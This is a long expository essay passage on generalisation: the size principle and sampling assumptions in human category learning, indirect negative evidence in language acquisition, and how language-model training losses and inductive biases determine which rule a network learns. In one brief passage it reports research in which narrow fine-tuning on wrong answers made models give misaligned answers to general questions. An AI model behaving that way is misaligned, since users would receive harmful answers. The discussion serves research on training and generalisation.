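Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) tested both effects with the same materials in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*. The objects were rectangles with a line inside, which varied in height for some participants and in position for others. People saw either four or twelve examples of category A. The examples always covered the same range and stayed on the screen while people judged new rectangles.

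In the first experiment, people also saw four examples of a category B. The eight extra examples of A made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to assign a rectangle between the two categories to A. When other participants rated probabilities instead of choosing a category, the extra examples had no clear effect.

The second experiment left out category B. This time the extra examples made people generalise more narrowly, with a fall of 13.3 points when they answered yes or no and 12.4 points when they rated probabilities. These falls are much larger than those Navarro and colleagues found, but the number of examples had tripled and the comparison covered only the region just beyond the examples.

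Neither standard model predicts both results. A Bayesian model that assumes strong sampling for each category predicts narrowing in both experiments. The similarity account predicts widening in the first and, unless it is adjusted, widening or no change in the second.

Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that people's sampling assumptions change with the task. If all the examples belong to one category, a natural assumption is that someone picked them from that category. If there are two categories, someone may have picked objects at random and then labelled them. In that case, seeing twelve As and four Bs is evidence that As are more common, which is a good reason to put a borderline object into A.

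A third experiment, with 298 people, tested this explanation by varying what participants heard about how the examples were chosen. Some heard that all sixteen examples were a random selection from a catalogue. They generalised category A more broadly than people who had seen only four examples of it. Others heard that a helpful teacher had chosen the eight extra examples from category A, and they answered almost exactly like the people who had seen four.

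The teacher's involvement therefore stopped people from taking the larger number of examples as a sign that As were common. But strong sampling also predicts that the extra examples should make people generalise more narrowly, and the data favoured no change over a general shift by about 9 to 1. Hendrickson and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain when people switch from one assumption to the other.

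### Evidence from similarity judgments

All these experiments depend on assumptions about which hypotheses people consider. Tenenbaum listed number rules by hand, and Xu and Tenenbaum built a tree of categories from people's similarity ratings. A prediction may fail because the assumed hypotheses are wrong, and a successful prediction may depend partly on the researcher's choices.

In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) instead get their hypotheses from existing data in which people describe objects by listing features such as "has wings" or "eats fruit". Each feature applies to a set of objects, so it can serve as a hypothesis with a known size. Researchers using this method still need a set of hypotheses, but they don't have to invent it or decide in advance how plausible each hypothesis is.

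The next step is to estimate how much each feature counts when people judge two objects to be similar. The model is

similarity of i and j = Σ w_k × f_ik × f_jk,

where f_ik is 1 if object i has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. Only shared features contribute, and each adds its weight w_k. Peterson and Griffiths find the weights that best reproduce people's similarity ratings, without telling the procedure anything about size. If the size principle holds and the features have similar priors, a feature's weight should be proportional to 1/size. Sharing a feature that only three animals have should make two animals seem more alike than sharing one that twenty have.

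Weights tended to be smaller for larger features. In 15 categories from a Belgian database, including birds, tools and professions, the correlation between log weight and log size averaged −0.43 and was statistically significant in every category except reptiles and mammals. In a second collection of 17 datasets, the average correlation was −0.63. For five sets of 120 images, Peterson and Griffiths used features from a neural network trained to recognise pictures and found correlations from −0.32 to −0.48.

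Peterson and Griffiths see this as support for the idea that the size principle may be a second universal law of generalisation, after one that Shepard proposed in 1987. I think that goes too far. A correlation of −0.43 means size accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the weights. The analysis also leaves out features with an estimated weight of zero, which were the large majority. Some of the strongest correlations in the second collection come from very little data. For example, the correlation of −1.00 for fish is based on only two features, and any two points lie on a straight line.

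The study also tests only part of the principle. Each judgment compares two objects, so the study can't show whether the preference for small hypotheses grows as examples accumulate. It also doesn't show that people assume strong sampling. Peterson and Griffiths cite earlier work by Navarro and Perfors showing that the same link between size and weight can arise if people simply look for features that group similar objects together.

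### The claim that fits the evidence

People do not always narrow a category when they see more examples. When there was a second category to compare it with, adding examples made them widen it. It is closer to the truth that people narrow when they believe the examples came from the category, but this has exceptions too. Most of Fernbach's strong-sampling group did not prefer the shorter argument, and a helpful teacher did not make people narrow in the two-category task.

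The evidence suggests that people often generalise more narrowly when all the examples come from one category, and they tend to do so more when someone seems to have chosen the examples from it. How much they narrow varies between people and tasks, and is often less than the formula for strong sampling predicts.

As in the number game, even a sceptical learner can narrow sharply if the competing hypotheses differ enough in size. This may partly explain why the effect is easy to see with Dalmatians and dogs but small with ranges on a line, where many competing hypotheses are almost the same size.

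Navarro and colleagues point out that, given enough examples, even a learner with only a slight belief in strong sampling (θ = 0.0001) would reach the same conclusion as one with θ = 1. In the number game, that learner would need about 3,100 powers of two to reach odds of 100 to 1. But some of their participants did not adjust their judgments at all as the examples accumulated, which fits a θ of 0.

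## What the training objective of a neural network rewards

People who narrow their generalisations seem to do so partly because they believe someone drew the examples from the category. A neural network has no such belief when training begins. Training adjusts its weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a stretch of text, so lowering the loss raises the likelihood of that text. Training can therefore reflect the size principle, but only if the text that the loss covers is more probable under the narrower rule.

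### The subset problem

Linguists have long argued about a version of this problem in which the learner is a child. English speakers say "the door opened" and "I opened the door". They also say "the rabbit disappeared", but not "I disappeared the rabbit". A child who concludes that all such verbs work both ways must somehow learn that *disappear* does not. Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, point out that parents rarely tell children that a sentence is ungrammatical, and that children ignore such corrections when they get them. The sentences a child hears fit the broad rule as well as the narrow one, just as every power of two is also an even number.

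In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that learning a language from positive examples alone can be impossible. Suppose the candidate languages include every finite collection of sentences, plus one infinite language that contains them all. To learn the infinite language, a learner has to settle on it after hearing some finite number of sentences. But those sentences also form a finite language, and if that is the true one, nothing the learner hears later will reveal the mistake. A learner that always avoids this mistake will never settle on the infinite language.

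In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when learning is still possible. Roughly, each candidate language must contain a finite set of sentences that no candidate nested inside it contains in full. In the matching strategy, Robert Berwick's *subset principle*, the learner starts with the smallest language that fits and widens it only when a sentence requires it. Pearl's teaching slides, *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, present this strategy as one way to apply the size principle to grammar. Tenenbaum's MIN method applies the same strategy to numbers.

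Children generalise more broadly than a strict subset principle predicts. Children who learn an invented verb in active sentences will also use it in passive ones, but a learner that always chose the smallest language that fits the examples would not.

Gold's proof also makes no assumption about how often each sentence appears, so the learner has to succeed even if the sentences arrive in an unhelpful order or some hardly ever appear. Hsu and Griffiths cite work by Angluin and others showing that the prospects for learning are much better if the sentences are drawn at random from the language. Statistical learners can then acquire fairly sophisticated grammars from positive examples, because the absence of a sentence becomes weak evidence against it, which linguists call *indirect negative evidence*.

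### One verb, two learners

Suppose a language has two constructions, A and B, and a learner hears a new verb ten times, always in A. The verb may occur only in A, or equally often in both.

One kind of learner tries to model which sentences occur. If the verb occurs only in construction A, all ten uses must be in A. If it occurs equally often in both constructions, the chance that all ten are in A is (1/2)^10. The ten sentences therefore favour "A only" by 1,024 to 1. This is the size principle applied to two hypotheses, one allowing a single construction and the other allowing two.

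Another kind of learner only judges whether the sentences it is given are grammatical. When it is given ten grammatical sentences with the verb in A, both rules predict the correct verdict with certainty each time, so the ratio stays at 1, as it does under weak sampling.

With x for the sentence, y for the verdict and h for the rule, the difference is easy to see in symbols:

P(x, y | h) = P(x | h) × P(y | x, h)

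A *generative* learner models both factors, or at least the first, while a *conditional* learner models only the second, the probability of the verdict given the sentence. Hsu and Griffiths call the conditional learner *discriminative*, the machine-learning term. The size of a rule affects only the first factor, so the size principle does not apply to a conditional learner.

The figure of 1,024 depends on how common B is. If B normally made up only a tenth of a verb's uses, ten As in a row would favour "A only" by 2.9 to 1, and it would take 66 in a row to pass 1,024 to 1.

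This helps explain a puzzle in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024). English speakers reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting" but accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although they have probably never heard either verb in the passive. About one utterance in ten is passive, so hearing *defenestrate* five times, always in the active, favours the hypothesis that it has no passive by only 1.7 to 1. *Last* is so common that a generative learner would have expected to hear it in the passive many times by now.

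The restriction can't simply be innate, because languages differ. English speakers can't say "Two buttons are had by the shirt", but the equivalent sentence is fine in Kinyarwanda.

### People learning an invented language

Hsu and Griffiths built both kinds of learner and gave them the same small artificial language, with four verbs and three possible word orders. One verb was grammatical in the first two orders, one only in the first and one only in the second. No verb was grammatical in the third. The fourth verb appeared 18 times in the first order, always correctly, and six times in the third as an example of a mistake. It never appeared in the second order.

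The generative model, which learned only from the grammatical sentences, classified the fourth verb as ungrammatical in the second order. The conditional model classified it as grammatical. In that model's training data, 27 of the 30 sentences that used the second order with other verbs were correct, and the fourth verb appeared in more correct sentences than incorrect ones. The data did not distinguish between the two rules, so the model's answer depended on these other patterns, which favoured the broader rule.

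The researchers then taught the language to 22 people, using cartoon scenes. Half learned from an adult character who always spoke correctly and a child character who always spoke incorrectly. The other half judged each sentence and then found out whether they were right. Both groups saw the same sentences with the same information about which were correct. Those who listened to the speakers overwhelmingly rejected the fourth verb in the second order, while most of those who judged sentences accepted it (p = 0.007).

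Hsu and Griffiths (2016) report this experiment again, along with two new ones, in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*. The language in the first experiment had more verbs with one word order than with two, which might have biased people against alternation. In the second experiment, with 50 people, the researchers balanced the numbers and told participants that some verbs might be grammatical in more than one context. In the third, with 80 people, the researchers replaced word orders with contractions. The groups differed in the same way in both new experiments.

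Participants who accepted the missing combination had still noticed that it was missing. In the original experiment, when they described scenes themselves, they put the fourth verb in the second order only 20% of the time. They had learned how often each pattern occurred, but did not infer that the missing combination was ungrammatical.

Some of the difference between the groups may have another cause. The group that learned from speakers had heard one verb nine times in each of two orders, yet rated sentences with that verb grammatical only about 70% of the time. The generative model does not predict this. Many of these participants said afterwards that they hadn't expected a verb to have two word orders. Hearing the child's mistakes may also have made them stricter in general. In a control experiment without the mistakes, the difference between the groups remained but was only marginally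 significant. All the participants were adults.

*Representing absence of evidence* (2020) questions the interpretation more directly. In one procedure, people knew whether a sentence was correct before and while they heard it, and in the other they learned this only afterwards. The procedures therefore differed in the order of information as well as in the supposed sampling assumption. The paper describes one simple error-correcting mechanism that could account for both groups. It learns to predict whether the sentence is correct from its words when this information comes last, and to predict the next words from this information and the preceding words when it comes first.

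If this alternative explanation is right, the experiments would be weaker evidence that people reason about how someone chose the sentences. But the distinction that matters for a neural network would still hold, because a learner that has to predict the words is penalised whenever it expects a construction that does not appear, while a learner that predicts only verdicts is not.

### What a language model learns from a missing passive

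In pretraining, a language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) The product of the probabilities it assigns to these words is the probability of the whole text, so pretraining is generative. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so a model that gives a high probability to a passive that never appears has less probability left for the words that do appear, and its loss is higher.

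In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) tested whether this is enough to learn exceptions like *last*. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as a person encounters by adolescence. The text had no labels marking sentences as ungrammatical. For each of 28 verbs, they measured how much worse the model scored a passive sentence than the matching active one, and compared this "passive drop" with ratings from English speakers. The correlation was 0.71, and both the models and the people treated *last*, *cost* and *resemble* as exceptions.

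The training text contained 5,666 uses of *last* outside the passive and four that the researchers' software tagged as passive. Some such examples were errors, such as "It was fun while it was lasted". A learner that ruled out the passive of *last* would have to give up that rule at the first typing error, so "almost never" is a safer hypothesis than "never".

Across all the verbs, however, the ratio of active to passive uses correlated only weakly with the models' judgments (0.21). A correlation also can't show that the missing passives caused the judgments. Verbs such as *last* also differ from *push* in meaning, which might explain both why the passive is rare and why it sounds odd.

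In their 2024 paper, Leong and Linzen therefore changed the training text. The verb *drop* is normally easy to use in the passive, and the corpus had 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences with it. In one altered version, they kept 3,253 of the active sentences but only 18 of the passive ones, to match the ratio for *last*, and trained models from scratch. They did the same for twelve pairs of verbs. The passive drop of the altered verb rose every time, by 2 to 4 points of log-probability. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the passive became about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to the active. Unaltered verbs showed no significant change.

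The closest match to the ten-sentence example is an experiment with an invented verb. The researchers put the verb in 0 to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. They left ordinary verbs in the remaining sentences to keep the total amount of text the same. The more active sentences with the invented verb a model was trained on, the larger its passive drop. As the size principle predicts, more examples of the same kind made the model favour the narrower pattern more strongly.

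This doesn't mean the networks compare two rules and calculate odds. Leong and Linzen acknowledge that it is unsurprising for a system trained to predict words to be sensitive to how often words occur together. The effect also explains only part of the exceptions. In eleven of the twelve pairs, the altered verb stayed easier to use in the passive than the verb whose ratio it now had.

Leong and Linzen also tested whether a verb is easier to use in the passive when it describes something happening to its object, as *murder* does and *border* does not. Putting *cost* and *resemble* into sentences about such actions reduced their passive drop. But in the invented-verb experiment, the difference was small and opposite to the prediction, though Leong and Linzen count it as support. The evidence that frequency matters is much more consistent.

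### When only the responses count

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on pairs of prompts and responses and calculate the loss on the responses alone. The model reads the prompt but does not have to predict it. With x_i for the i-th prompt and y_i for its response, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(y_i | x_i).

This is *conditional training*, which uses the same network and word-by-word prediction as pretraining but leaves the words of the prompts out of the sum.

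Take the dataset of bad medical answers and two *policies*, meaning two complete ways of responding to prompts. One gives bad answers to medical questions and good answers to everything else. The other gives bad answers to everything. Suppose they assign the same probabilities to every possible response to each medical question in the dataset. Every term in the sum is then the same for both policies, so their losses are equal. The likelihood ratio is

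Π P_narrow(y_i | x_i) / P_broad(y_i | x_i) = 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1.

Another thousand medical questions add another thousand 1s to the sum. The policies' answers to questions about cars do not affect it, because it includes no such questions.

The ratio changes only when the dataset contains a prompt that the two policies answer differently. Suppose the developer adds one question about cars, paired with a good answer that the narrow policy would give with a probability of 99% and the broad policy with a probability of 1%. That example favours the narrow policy by 99 to 1, whereas adding any number of medical questions would not change the ratio.

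Training may be more likely to produce one policy than the other even when both have equal loss on the examples. The starting weights, the way training updates them, and any terms added to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, can each favour one policy. These influences are part of the inductive bias, not evidence from the examples.

Experiments that hold one part of the prompt fixed give an idea of how much the loss leaves undetermined. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins in every answer. Each run used one of 15 system prompts for all its examples, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The training data in a run therefore contained no evidence about what the model should do under a different system prompt. The goblin mentions spread widely to other system prompts when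 the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed largely confined to the training prompt when it was one of some others.

Adding the prompts to the loss would bring in the size principle only if the probability of the prompts, P(x | h), depended on the rule h. Suppose there are ten equally common subjects. If the learner assumes that the questions come from whatever subjects the bad advice covers, a medical question has a probability of 1 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad rule, so each example favours the narrow rule by 10 to 1. But if the model learns separately that the questions are medical and that the answers are bad, the probability of the questions is the same under both rules and cancels out. The learner has to treat the choice of questions as evidence about how far the behaviour extends, as people do when they suspect that a teacher picked the examples.

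### Why the principle can still act on outputs

Conditional training does favour narrow rules about what the model should *produce*. Suppose the number game is turned into a fine-tuning dataset in which each prompt names a number and asks whether the program accepts it, and the response is always "yes". The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are then in the prompts, not the responses, so the four examples support "powers of two" and "even numbers" equally.

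Now suppose that each prompt asks for a number the program accepts, and the responses are 16, 8, 2 and 64. If a model is equally likely to pick any number its rule allows, these responses favour "powers of two" by the same 4,800 to 1 as four random draws. This is because the numbers are now in the responses, which the loss covers, rather than in the prompts, which it ignores.

On the medical dataset, a policy therefore loses likelihood if it gives probability to kinds of answer that the dataset does not contain. Suppose all the training answers are wrong but polite, and that one policy is always politely wrong while another is rude half the time but otherwise the same. Each example favours the polite policy by 2 to 1, so a hundred examples favour it by about 10^30 to 1. Training will make rude answers to medical questions less likely, even though the dataset contains no rude answers marked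 as mistakes.

But the range of answers narrows only for prompts in the dataset, so a policy could be politely wrong about medicine and rude about cars without raising its loss. Its behaviour on other prompts again depends on the inductive bias, which may well carry over both the politeness and the errors.

A fine-tuned model may closely reproduce the style and even the typical length of its training answers, because every departure lowers the likelihood it assigns to them. Matching the outputs this closely is not evidence that the model has also learned to confine the behaviour to its training prompts, though the two effects are easily confused.

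### Could pretraining have taught the principle already?

One objection is that fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which was trained to predict questions as well as answers. Its training data included forums, textbooks and exam papers, in which the choice of questions often gives information about the source. For example, a long page of medical questions with bad answers probably comes from someone who is bad at medicine or is writing about medical errors. A pretrained model may therefore already treat examples as draws from the concept it is supposed to learn, and may continue to do so during fine-tuning.

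The idea is plausible for in-context learning. All the examples are in the prompt together, so the model can in principle use the fact that every question is medical in its next prediction. Pretraining would have rewarded this whenever it helped to predict real documents.

Fine-tuning usually works differently, because the model processes each example separately. The update from the five-hundredth medical question depends on that question, its answer and the current state of training. Earlier questions affect it only through the changes they have already made to the weights and to any running averages the training procedure keeps. The loss never compares the whole collection of questions with what a broader rule would predict.

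Pretraining could still have an indirect effect by leaving the weights in a state where an update on a medical question changes medical answers a lot and other answers very little. Repeated updates could then produce something like the size principle, even though the fine-tuning loss does not favour it. The derivation can't exclude this because it covers only the loss.

A strong version of the objection can be tested. If models treated their fine-tuning prompts as strongly sampled, narrow datasets should almost always produce narrow behaviour. With ten equally common subjects, the narrow rule would be more probable by the seventh medical question, even if the prior favoured the broad rule by a million to one. Yet *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that fine-tuning on wrong answers from a single field produced misaligned answers to general questions. In the experiments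 by Zhao and colleagues, every example had the same system prompt. A learner of this kind should have judged that very unlikely to be a coincidence and kept the goblins to that prompt, but the models did not do so when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

That case is not quite decisive, because a model might reasonably treat such a bland instruction as normal rather than as a special context. The goblins also stayed put under some other system prompts, which is compatible with a weaker version of the objection, in which pretraining teaches a model that certain contexts are good reasons to behave differently.

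Leong and Linzen's results can't answer this question, because their models learned the invented verb during pretraining, with every word included in the loss. A direct test would fine-tune the same pretrained model on increasing numbers of distinct questions from one subject, compute the loss only on the answers and keep the number of training steps fixed. If the behaviour spread less to other subjects as the number of questions grew, but stayed equally strong on the original subject, the model would be following something like the size principle. This tendency would have to come from what the model had learned before fine-tuning, so models with different pretraining might show it to different degrees.

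## Which rule a network picks when several fit

When two rules fit the examples equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. For a rule learned from the prompt, that bias comes from what the model learned in earlier training about which rules are likely. For a rule learned by updating the weights, the bias also depends on how the network is built and trained.

In both cases, researchers often find a preference for the simpler rule, which is not always the narrower one. Many of the experiments compare rules that aren't nested.

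### Occam's razor in the prompt

One explanation of a series of coin flips is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The second explanation is more flexible because it includes the fair coin as a special case and can match any proportion of heads.

After 5 heads in 10 flips, a fair coin is a better explanation than a coin of unknown bias. A fair coin gives exactly 5 heads 24.6% of the time. A coin of unknown bias is equally likely to give any number of heads from 0 to 10, so it gives 5 heads 9.1% of the time. The ratio is about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. With 8 heads, the ratio is about 2.1 to 1 in favour of the unknown bias, because it allows for coins that favour heads.

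Statisticians call this effect a *Bayesian Occam's razor*. It resembles the size principle, because an explanation that allows for more outcomes has to give each of them less probability, but it builds up much more slowly. Fifty heads in 100 flips favour a fair coin over a coin of unknown bias by only 8 to 1, while 100 random powers of two would favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 10^92 to 1. This is because the coin of unknown bias might land heads 49% or 51% of the time, which would produce almost the same flips as a fair coin.

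*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, make the same trade-off when they learn from a prompt. The main test used Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols just before it. In an order-1 chain, the probability depends on only the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference.

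Researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from random chains. In half the chains, the next symbol depended on only the last symbol (order 1), and in the other half it depended on the last three (order 3). They then gave the model sequences from new chains. It could base its predictions on counts of what had followed the last symbol earlier in the sequence, or of what had followed the last three. On an order-1 chain, both methods work if the sequence is long enough, but the three-symbol counts are noisier because each combination of three symbols appears less often. The model's predictions matched the one-symbol counts on order-1 sequences and the three-symbol counts on order-3 sequences.

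The Bayesian explanation compares how probable the whole sequence X is under each order s. For V symbols and a long sequence of length T,

log P(X | s) ≈ log-likelihood of the best-fitting order-s chain − (V^s × (V − 1) / 2) × log T.

The last term penalises complexity, because V^s × (V − 1) is the number of free probabilities in a chain of order s. With three symbols, that is 6 for order 1 and 54 for order 3. On an order-1 sequence, both families fit about equally well, so the smaller penalty favours order 1. On an order-3 sequence, the order-3 family fits better, and its advantage grows in proportion to T, so it soon outweighs the extra penalty, which grows only with log T.

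Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression, where each example pairs a list of numbers with a weighted sum of them. In the simple family of rules, only the first half of the numbers count. The complex family can use all of them, and it includes the simple family because a weight can be zero. With 15 examples from the simple family, each containing 20 numbers, a solution that uses 10 weights and one that uses all 20 both fit perfectly. The transformer's predictions were much closer to the 10-weight solution.

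Another of their tests is closer to the number game. A simple grammar produces only the strings "ab" and "ba", and a complex grammar can also produce "aa" and "bb", so the rules are nested like "powers of two" and "even numbers". After a series of strings from the simple grammar, the model's predictions closely matched that grammar. If the complex grammar produced all four strings equally often, ten such strings would favour the simple one by 1,024 to 1. In the experiment, the frequencies varied at random between grammars, so some complex grammars rarely produced "aa" or "bb", which lowers the ratio to 26 to 1.

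The models had to learn this preference for simpler rules. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains kept using three-symbol counts on order-1 sequences, as a Bayesian learner would if its prior excluded order-1 chains. Drawing a tenth of the training sequences from order-1 chains was enough to teach the one-symbol method. But a model trained on orders 1 and 3 had no clear method for order-2 sequences, and it treated order-4 sequences as if they were order 3. So the preference applies mainly among the kinds of rule that appeared in training.

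Ordinary pretraining covers rules of varying complexity, so it could teach a similar preference. Deora and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, for this preference. Each example in the prompt was a string of five to seven bits with a label. The label matched both the first bit and the majority of three chosen bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. On a new string where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers moved towards that rule.

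These two rules are not nested, and each gives the label 1 to half of all strings, so the size principle favours neither and GPT-4's choice reflects a prior preference. That preference may be for simplicity, but the simple rule always used the first bit, which could also stand out because of its position.

### When the simpler strategy is the broader one

In the Markov chains, the simpler family was the narrower one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) covers a case where the simpler rule is the broader one.

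In one task, a transformer is given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. All the training sequences come from a fixed set of urns. The model can learn a *memorising* strategy, which treats any new urn as one of the training urns, or a *generalising* strategy, which allows for any mixture of balls. The strategies are nested because the urns allowed by memorising are a subset of those allowed by generalising.

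Suppose the training set contains only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and 7 of 10 draws from a new urn are red. The memorising strategy treats the new urn as the 90% urn and predicts about a 90% chance that the next ball is red. The generalising strategy predicts a 67% chance.

Memorising, the narrow strategy, predicts the training sequences better because it gives no probability to urns that never appear. Like the size principle, this advantage favours the narrow strategy more strongly as training continues. But simplicity favours generalising, the broad strategy, because it takes only a short formula, while memorising requires a list of urns that gets longer as the training set becomes more varied.

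Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two influences in one expression:

log odds of memorising to generalising = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much memorising lowers the average loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each needs. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained transformers.

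With a moderate number of urns, the complexity term dominates early in training and the model generalises broadly. Later the loss term dominates and the model memorises instead. Adding urns delays this switch more than proportionally. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those of the transformers on this task, and it did similarly well on two others. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was weaker.

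The result comes from small transformers with two main strategies, and it relies on a rough estimate of complexity. Still, it shows that a network can use the broad rule for a while even though the narrow one fits its training data better. The model applies these strategies within the prompt, but changes to its weights determine which one it uses.

### Copying an image or repeating an answer

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a network, when learning a rule directly in its weights, to learn simple functions before, or instead of, more complicated ones that fit the examples equally well. A function may count as simple because, for example, it has a short description, needs only small weights or ignores most of the input. Different networks can also have different biases.

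An older experiment shows this with a single training example. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce one image of a handwritten 7. A network could learn the identity function, which copies any input image, or a constant function, which always produces the same 7. These rules are not nested, because they require different outputs for every other image.

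Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, learned to copy new images fairly accurately when they had up to about five layers. With 20 layers, they produced the 7 for every input. At intermediate depths, their output resembled that of an edge detector.

Fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, behaved differently. With one layer, the network reproduced whatever part of a new image resembled the 7 and turned the rest into noise. This happened because training on one image changes how the weights respond to that image but leaves their random starting response to everything else unchanged. Deeper fully connected networks tended towards the constant function.

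Depth had this effect even in linear networks, where extra layers don't let the network represent any more functions, so the bias must come from how training changes the weights. It also depends on the data. A 20-layer convolutional network trained on 60,000 digits copied images reasonably well, including images that weren't digits.

Constant answers also appear in networks that go on to learn the right rule. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks start by giving roughly the average of all the training answers, whatever the input, and only later learn to tell the inputs apart. People who learned a similar categorisation task over three days showed signs of the same early phase.

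Rubruck and colleagues proved that a simplified network must first pass through a phase in which it gives the same answer to every input. The examples all push the shared part of the answer in the same direction, so it grows quickly, while the pushes that would separate one input from another partly cancel. A rule that ignores the input applies in every context, so learning can begin with very broad generalisation and become more selective later. The phase can be short. Wurgaft and colleagues found that a constant answer very soon described their transformers' behaviour poorly.

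### How much room a function takes up

Another explanation of simplicity bias starts from the fact that many settings of the weights produce the same function. Training from a random start may be more likely to reach a function that takes up a larger share of the possible settings. Simple functions tend to have a larger share because they leave more weights free to vary. For example, if a network ignores an input because one weight is zero, the weights that would have processed that input further can take any value.

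The *local learning coefficient* measures how much room there is around a particular solution. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's loss, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε shrinks, the volume falls roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that more settings still work as the tolerance tightens, so in this sense the solution is simpler.

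In the simplest case, the loss rises with the square of the error in each weight that affects it. Each of these weights adds ½ to λ, and the others add nothing. Dividing ε by 100 then divides the volume by 10 if one weight affects the loss and by 100 if two do.

For a Bayesian learner with n examples, a solution's penalty is about λ × log n, where λ is the solution's coefficient. The penalty for Markov chains has the same form, where λ is half the number of open probabilities. But ordinary training is not Bayesian inference and doesn't pick weight settings at random, so experiments are needed to test whether λ predicts what a network learns.

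### Two groups with a shared table

A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must meet a few conditions, such as every combination being reversible. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The group's multiplication table has 120 × 120 entries. Small networks trained on a random 40% of these can predict the rest correctly, often long after they have learned the training entries perfectly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

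In one version of this task, the training examples fit two rules. Researchers matched the 120 rearrangements to the elements of a different group of the same size. In both groups, an element consists of one of 60 "even" rearrangements and a switch that is on or off. The switch affects how the rearrangements combine in the original group, while the two parts combine separately in the other. The two groups' tables agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 entries (55%), and the researchers trained networks on exactly those entries.

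Neither rule is broader than the other. Each fills in the whole table, and they disagree on every entry outside the training set.

Of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, about 90 learned neither group. About four learned the original group and about six learned the other, which is too few to show a preference. The researchers then trained 10,000 networks on a pair of smaller groups with 24 elements each. Of these networks, 6.5% learned the group of rearrangements of four objects, 0.5% learned the other group and 93% learned neither.

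The networks that learned the more popular of these two groups tended to have lower local learning coefficients than those that learned the other, as the volume explanation predicts. But they also tended to have smaller weights and a lower final training loss. The coefficient and the loss were so closely correlated that the experiment can't separate their effects. Many networks that learned neither group also had low coefficients.

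In another pair, the networks only learned the group in which the order of combining elements makes no difference. That group looks simpler, but the researchers could not find a measure of complexity that predicted in general which group the networks would learn. The evidence suggests that simplicity matters but doesn't show which kind.

A network can fail to learn either group and still do more than memorise its examples. When the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the shared entries, the networks always got the other shared entries right, and some also learned one of the full tables. The rest generalised reliably only to the shared entries, where both rules give the same answer.

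Small disturbances to the weights also showed that a network's choice was not fixed at the start of training but became stable well before the network's answers on new entries revealed which group it was learning.

### Grammar tests

Researchers have used a similar design to test whether networks learn grammatical rules based on word order or on sentence structure. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a network could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the *linear* rule) or move the main clause's auxiliary (the *hierarchical* rule). Both rules give "Will the dog bark?" For "The dog that has slept will bark", the linear rule gives "Has the dog that slept will bark?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that has slept bark?" The rules are not nested, because they can give different outputs for the same sentence.

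McCoy and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on examples that fitted both rules. The networks learned the hierarchical rule only when their input included the sentence structure. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) then reported that transformers strongly favoured the linear rule, even though they did best on sentences like the ones in training.

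Murty and colleagues (2023) later found that transformers do begin to follow the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they get every training example right. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja and colleagues also studied transformers trained from scratch, so that earlier exposure to language could not have given them the preference. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites several studies in which pretraining did give language models a hierarchical bias.

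The result can also depend on chance. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a test in which networks classify strings of brackets. They can learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only strings in which the brackets match up properly. The second rule is strictly narrower, because every string that fits it also fits the first, while ")(" fits only the first.

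LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, consistently learned the narrow, hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on their settings and random seed. A preference for short descriptions would not easily explain why the LSTMs learned the narrow rule, because that rule takes a longer program to check. A program that checks for equal numbers only has to keep a running total and check that it ends at zero, while one that checks for matching must also check that the total never falls below zero.

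### What earlier training makes easy

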